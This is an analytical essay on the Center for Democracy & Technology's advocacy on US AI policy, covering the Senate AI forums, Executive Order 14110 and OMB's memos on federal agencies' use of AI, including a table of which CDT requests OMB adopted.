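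Jain also partly answered the question Givens had left open in March about who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI product. One company may assemble the data, another train the model, a third build a chatbot on it, and a fourth offer the chatbot to customers. Jain thought liability could depend on what caused the harm and who was best placed to prevent it. Miller reports him saying that most participants agreed on the second factor. The principle is reasonable, but a victim would still need to find out what each company had done, and Jain acknowledged that people often can't tell whether AI was involved.

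### Closed doors and industry's share of the seats

The forums drew criticism from the start. At the first forum, in September, more than 65 senators listened to 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The senators could not ask questions, and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren said closed sessions for "tech giants" set a "terrible precedent". Miller estimated that about 60% of the guests were public figures from major technology companies.

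Schumer defended the forums by arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) at the sixth forum, he said that bringing together a balanced group had been "a top priority." The attendance figures by then partly supported his claim. Of the 108 participants so far, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities. The later forum on national security was less balanced, with 21 attendees but representatives of only two civil liberties groups and one union to question the technology and defense companies.

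The hosts also published participants' written statements, including those in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders could therefore read what Givens and Andreessen had asked for, but not how senators responded or who spoke the most. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had spoken a good deal. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she had not had time to raise discrimination in banking again.

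In June, Givens had urged Congress not to let work on AI safety happen "behind closed doors with only companies in attendance". The forums were held behind closed doors, but groups like CDT attended. After the October session, she called the forums "an important exercise" and said the disagreement over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem "completely insurmountable". She added that what mattered was what would happen when Congress started "putting pen to paper".

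### The Senate roadmap and what followed

The forums ended in December. On 15 May 2024 the four hosts, as the Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap for congressional committees. It called for a comprehensive privacy law, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI, according to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024). Givens had asked for all of these. She and many other groups had also wanted committees to write laws for their own sectors, and the roadmap assigned the committees that work, according to Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy*.

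The road map's most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. Schumer called the plan "balanced", and the software trade group BSA welcomed its focus on innovation, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Givens had asked for research funding too, but specifically for ways to find and reduce harms.

The Senate's AI roadmap disappointed privacy advocates. EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) found "few meaningful proposals" on safety and harmful effects, and called the document a roadmap for developing AI rather than regulating it. Frazier's *The Road to Regulating AI* (2024) noted that critics also complained about the roadmap's lack of detail. For CDT, this was a serious weakness, since Givens had warned that vague standards would let companies certify themselves.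 The roadmap endorsed several of her goals but left committees to decide what companies would have to do.

That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive privacy law or a general requirement to assess AI systems. The next Congress acted on a small part of her list by passing the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It covers some of the deepfake extortion that Givens had raised at the forum, but not scams that use a cloned voice.

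Lawmakers were still introducing AI bills in 2026, including a Workforce Transparency Act listed in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Rocco writes in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework Public* that the Trump White House drafted a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and reportedly planned to keep it confidential.

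## How did CDT respond to Executive Order 14110, and what did it obtain?

CDT welcomed Executive Order 14110 but said Congress still had to act. It then asked OMB for detailed changes to the draft memo on agencies' own use of AI. OMB adopted few of them in full. The final memo made waivers more public, but it did not cover federal grants or national security systems. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced the memo that April, keeping many of its safeguards but dropping specific duties on discrimination.

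### The order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. On civil rights, he told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department to publish guidance on tenant screening. The health and agriculture departments had to address automated decisions in public benefits, including appeals to human reviewers. He gave OMB 150 days to issue instructions on agencies' own use of AI, with minimum safeguards drawn partly from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. He also told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The requirement would at first cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, according to the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development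 and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

In a small provision related to CDT's work on disability, Biden encouraged but did not require the Access Board, which sets federal accessibility standards, to advise on AI that analyzes gaze, gait and hand motions. CDT had raised similar problems with OSTP in January 2022.

### First reactions

Givens praised the order for covering both "the emergent risks of sophisticated foundation models" and the ways AI already affected people's rights, as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable Reactions* (2023). She had asked Congress to address both at the Senate forum a week earlier. The White House (2023) also listed CDT as a supporter, though the CDT tweet it quoted predated the order and said little beyond calling it "a new milestone".

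Samir Jain was more reserved. "By definition, an executive order is somewhat limited," he said in Digiday's *Biden’s new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*, adding that it was important for Congress to act. Digiday gave examples of these limits. The Commerce Department could write guidance on watermarking AI-generated content but could not make companies follow it. The White House could change how agencies handled personal data, including data they bought from brokers, but not how companies handled it.

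The order also fell short of what CDT and its allies had requested in their August letter, which asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding himself. He left most of the details to OMB, which was to use practices from the Blueprint "where appropriate".

Some critics thought Biden had gone too far. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objected to his use of the Defense Production Act to regulate a new technology, because the law was meant to help industry supply what the country needs in a national security crisis. This is a serious objection to the reporting rules for developers. It applies much less to the instructions to agencies, because a president has broad authority over how the executive branch does its work and Congress had already told OMB to issue guidance on AI.

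Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, said it was unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement's use of AI. The text largely supports this concern. The order gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, police surveillance and crime prediction, but did not itself restrict any of these uses. Federal police would have to follow OMB's minimum practices, subject to exceptions, but state and local police would not. The order had nothing like the warrant requirement for facial recognition that Givens had proposed to senators in June.

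### How the draft memo worked

OMB was already late with the guidance that Congress had required in 2020. The executive order set a new deadline, and OMB published a draft on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order.

OMB's draft presumed, for example, that software for flagging fraudulent benefit claims affected people's rights. An agency that wanted to use such software would have to write an impact assessment, test the software, check whether it treated some groups worse than others, and consult the people it affected. The agency would also have to tell people about the software and give them a way to reach a human. An agency that could not meet these minimum practices would have to stop using the system.

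The agency's chief AI officer, a post the order created, could waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency would also describe the software in its AI use case inventory.

### CDT's comments of 5 December 2023

On the last day for comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) sent OMB a 24-page response. It praised the draft for turning parts of the Blueprint into requirements and asked OMB to keep every item on the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. Most of its requests were about uses the draft left out and ways agencies could avoid the rules.

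The largest omission was federal grants. The draft covered AI that agencies used themselves but not AI that they paid others to use. Public housing authorities, for example, had used emergency safety grants from the housing department to buy surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition. They used the cameras to catch tenants breaking their leases, including in ways unrelated to safety, and to evict them. CDT wanted each chief AI officer to manage the risks of such grants, such as by having lawyers review them before the agency awarded the money.

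CDT also asked OMB to expand its list of presumed rights-impacting uses to include the surveillance of public housing tenants and the use of AI to interfere with union organizing. It was concerned that the draft did not clearly cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates civil and administrative violations as well as crimes. CDT cited a report that ICE had run facial recognition on the driver's license photos of one in three American adults.

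Even a good list would miss some cases, and agency staff would have to judge those themselves. CDT doubted they could do this without help. In one study, graduate-level computer scientists who looked for the risks in an AI system made poor judgments about who might be harmed and how. CDT therefore wanted OMB to publish guidance with worked examples, set up an interagency working group, and name an official agencies could consult.

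CDT also asked for agencies to compare AI with non-AI options. The draft required them to document a system's expected benefit, but a system can be useful and still be worse than hiring more staff or simplifying a form. A comparison would also help people consulted by an agency about whether to keep a system. I think this was one of CDT's best proposals, because it would take little effort and addressed the decision whether to use AI at all, which agencies make before any of the other safeguards apply.

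Checking for discrimination is harder, because agencies often don't know the race or other characteristics of the people they serve. In one review, 21 of 25 agencies called this lack of data a barrier to their equity plans. The Government Accountability Office had also heard of employees who "prefer to remain unaware" of bias because of the legal risk. CDT wanted OMB to explain how agencies could collect such data safely, and when they could instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. It also suggested that agencies or their vendors should have to look for a less discriminatory version of an algorithm. It cited research finding that an equally accurate one almost always exists, and said that looking for it usually costs little. The low cost is more plausible for a developer choosing between several versions of a model than for an agency that has bought a finished product, where the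 search would depend largely on the vendor.

CDT worried that agencies would be tempted to use waivers to skip the safeguards. It wanted a strong presumption against granting waivers, and pointed out that courts have refused to let agencies bypass normal rulemaking merely to meet their own efficiency goals. CDT argued that an agency that had caused its own delay should not be able to cite lack of time as grounds for a waiver.

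CDT argued that the usual procurement process is poorly suited to AI. Agencies try to pick the best vendor at the start and then often sign contracts of about five years, but an AI system can get worse as conditions change. All the experts CDT had interviewed for a forthcoming report doubted that agencies were seriously planning to monitor AI after buying it. CDT wanted OMB to publish a standard questionnaire for vendors, encourage agencies to test products before buying them, and have lawyers review contracts for high-risk systems.

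Finally, CDT wanted better inventories of agencies' AI uses. Stanford researchers who looked at 220 agencies found that three in four of those potentially required to publish an inventory had not done so. Some may have had no AI to report, but nearly half of the 49 agencies with publicly known uses had not published one. Published entries could also be useless, such as one from the National Institutes of Health that read, in full, "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats". CDT wanted each entry to explain what the system did and why, whether the agency considered it high-risk, and whether it had a waiver, with a link to the impact assessment. For secret uses, it proposed a classified annex that congressional committees and other overseers could read.

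### Nine groups, one list

In January 2024, CDT and eight other groups, including the ACLU, EPIC, Upturn and the Brennan Center, combined their requests in a five-page summary, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*. Some of the requests went further than CDT's own comments. For instance, the groups asked OMB to reconsider the exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and to ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition.

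The summary also gives the page on which each group made each request. Eight of the nine groups asked for changes to waivers and other exceptions. Four wanted the memo to cover federally funded programs, and three, including CDT, wanted the comparison with non-AI options. The summary lists only CDT's comments beside the request for a mandatory central inventory.

### What OMB adopted

OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. In the memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Young (2024) set out the requirements. OMB explained many of its choices in a separate reply to commenters. The table compares CDT's main requests with the result.

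| CDT's request | Final memo | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Make chief AI officers responsible for grants that fund AI | Their listed duties do not include grants | No |
| Presume that monitoring public housing tenants affects rights | The list includes it | Yes |
| Cover more immigration enforcement | The list includes biometric checks and location tracking, but not everything CDT wanted | Partly |
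| Add interference with union activity | The list includes workplace surveillance but does not name unions | No |
| Review the list regularly, with public comment | OMB moved the list to an appendix so it could revise it more easily, but created no new review process | Partly |
| Compare AI with non-AI options | Agencies that cannot measure a benefit in numbers must show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | Partly |
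| Require a search for less discriminatory algorithms | Agencies must test for disparities and reduce harmful ones, but need not search for alternatives | No |
| Restrict waivers and publish them | Chief AI officers still grant waivers, but must recertify them yearly and publish a summary of each | Partly |
| Set rules for buying AI | The memo makes recommendations and leaves more detailed rules for later | Partly |
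| Label high-risk uses in inventories and justify each label | Agencies must label them from 2024 and describe the risks, but need not justify every label | Partly |
| Publish impact assessments | Agencies need not publish them | No |
| Require one central inventory | Each agency posts its own | No |

OMB adopted only one of CDT's requests in full, which was to add tenant monitoring to the list. That change accomplished less without CDT's request on grants. The memo applied only to AI used by or on behalf of federal agencies, so it did not bind the local housing authorities that had bought the cameras CDT complained about.

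The definition of AI left another gap. Some commenters wanted OMB to explicitly include automated decision systems, and the joint summary asked it to cover less advanced algorithms. OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). A federal version of Michigan's MiDAS could therefore fall outside the rules.

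None of the matches in the table proves that CDT changed OMB's mind, because OMB received 208 submissions and many groups wanted the same things. For example, CDT asked for a working group across agencies, and OMB did promise to share templates and lessons through a council of chief AI officers. But Biden had already ordered OMB to set up an interagency council before CDT filed its comments. CDT's request for a central inventory would have been a better test of its own influence, but OMB did not include it in the memo.

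Businesses also got some of what they wanted. The Security Industry Association had asked for definitions limited to truly high-risk uses and for more protection of companies' proprietary information. The association wrote in *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) that the final memo addressed its concerns "in several ways".

### Verdicts on the final memo

CDT's Ridhi Shetty thought the requirements showed that the government was taking human review and oversight of AI seriously, according to IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*. CDT's partners were more critical. The ACLU approved of the broad list of uses presumed to be high-risk but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. The Brennan Center (2024) objected that nobody outside the government would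 review an agency's decision to opt out. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* also criticized the rule that a system counted as high-risk only if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could avoid the safeguards by arguing that its software only advised staff, even if they nearly always followed the advice.

OMB said it had no choice about excluding AI that was part of a national security system, because Biden's order excluded it and reserved the subject for a separate memorandum. Commenters had warned that agencies might use the exclusion to shield systems for policing or immigration, but OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify. That answers part of the concern, but outsiders still cannot check how an agency applies the definition. OMB accepted neither the joint request to reconsider the exclusion, which CDT had signed, nor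 CDT's own proposal for a classified annex, which would have given overseers some view of these systems. The separate memorandum came in October 2024, with a framework for managing AI risks in national security, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

CDT kept working on procurement, which OMB had left for later. It filed another set of comments on 29 April 2024 (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024), and OMB issued a separate memo on buying AI, M-24-18, that autumn.

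### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not end M-24-10, because the memo also rested on two statutes. Three days later Trump signed his own AI order, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. He also told OMB to revise its memos to fit the new policy. CDT sent the administration comments in March.

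That month the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) urged the administration to keep the inventories. The first Trump administration had created them by executive order in 2020. Congress later put them into law in the Advancing American AI Act, so they were better protected than the parts of M-24-10 that depended on OMB's judgment.

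On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with the memo M-25-21, which merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and kept the "principal basis" test that EPIC had criticized. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, write impact assessments, monitor results, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They also kept their chief AI officers, waivers and yearly inventories.

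The losses were mostly in civil rights. OMB dropped the specific requirements that agencies test for disparities between groups, notify people harmed by a decision, and let people opt out where practicable. Impact assessments still had to consider civil rights, but agencies had more freedom to decide what that meant. CDT had spent several pages of its 2023 comments trying to strengthen the requirement on disparities.

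Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the new minimum practices to high-impact systems or stop using them. In late 2026, the inventories were still the main public record of which systems agencies considered high-impact.

The change was greater for developers of the largest models. Biden had tried to make them report to the government, but in June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary frameworks for testing and securing advanced models and avoided mandatory rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *White House Releases Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). CDT's Jain said the order "takes steps to address" the threats that advanced models pose to companies and critical infrastructure, but CDT also raised concerns, according to McCarter & English's *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI Lawyer Says* (2026).
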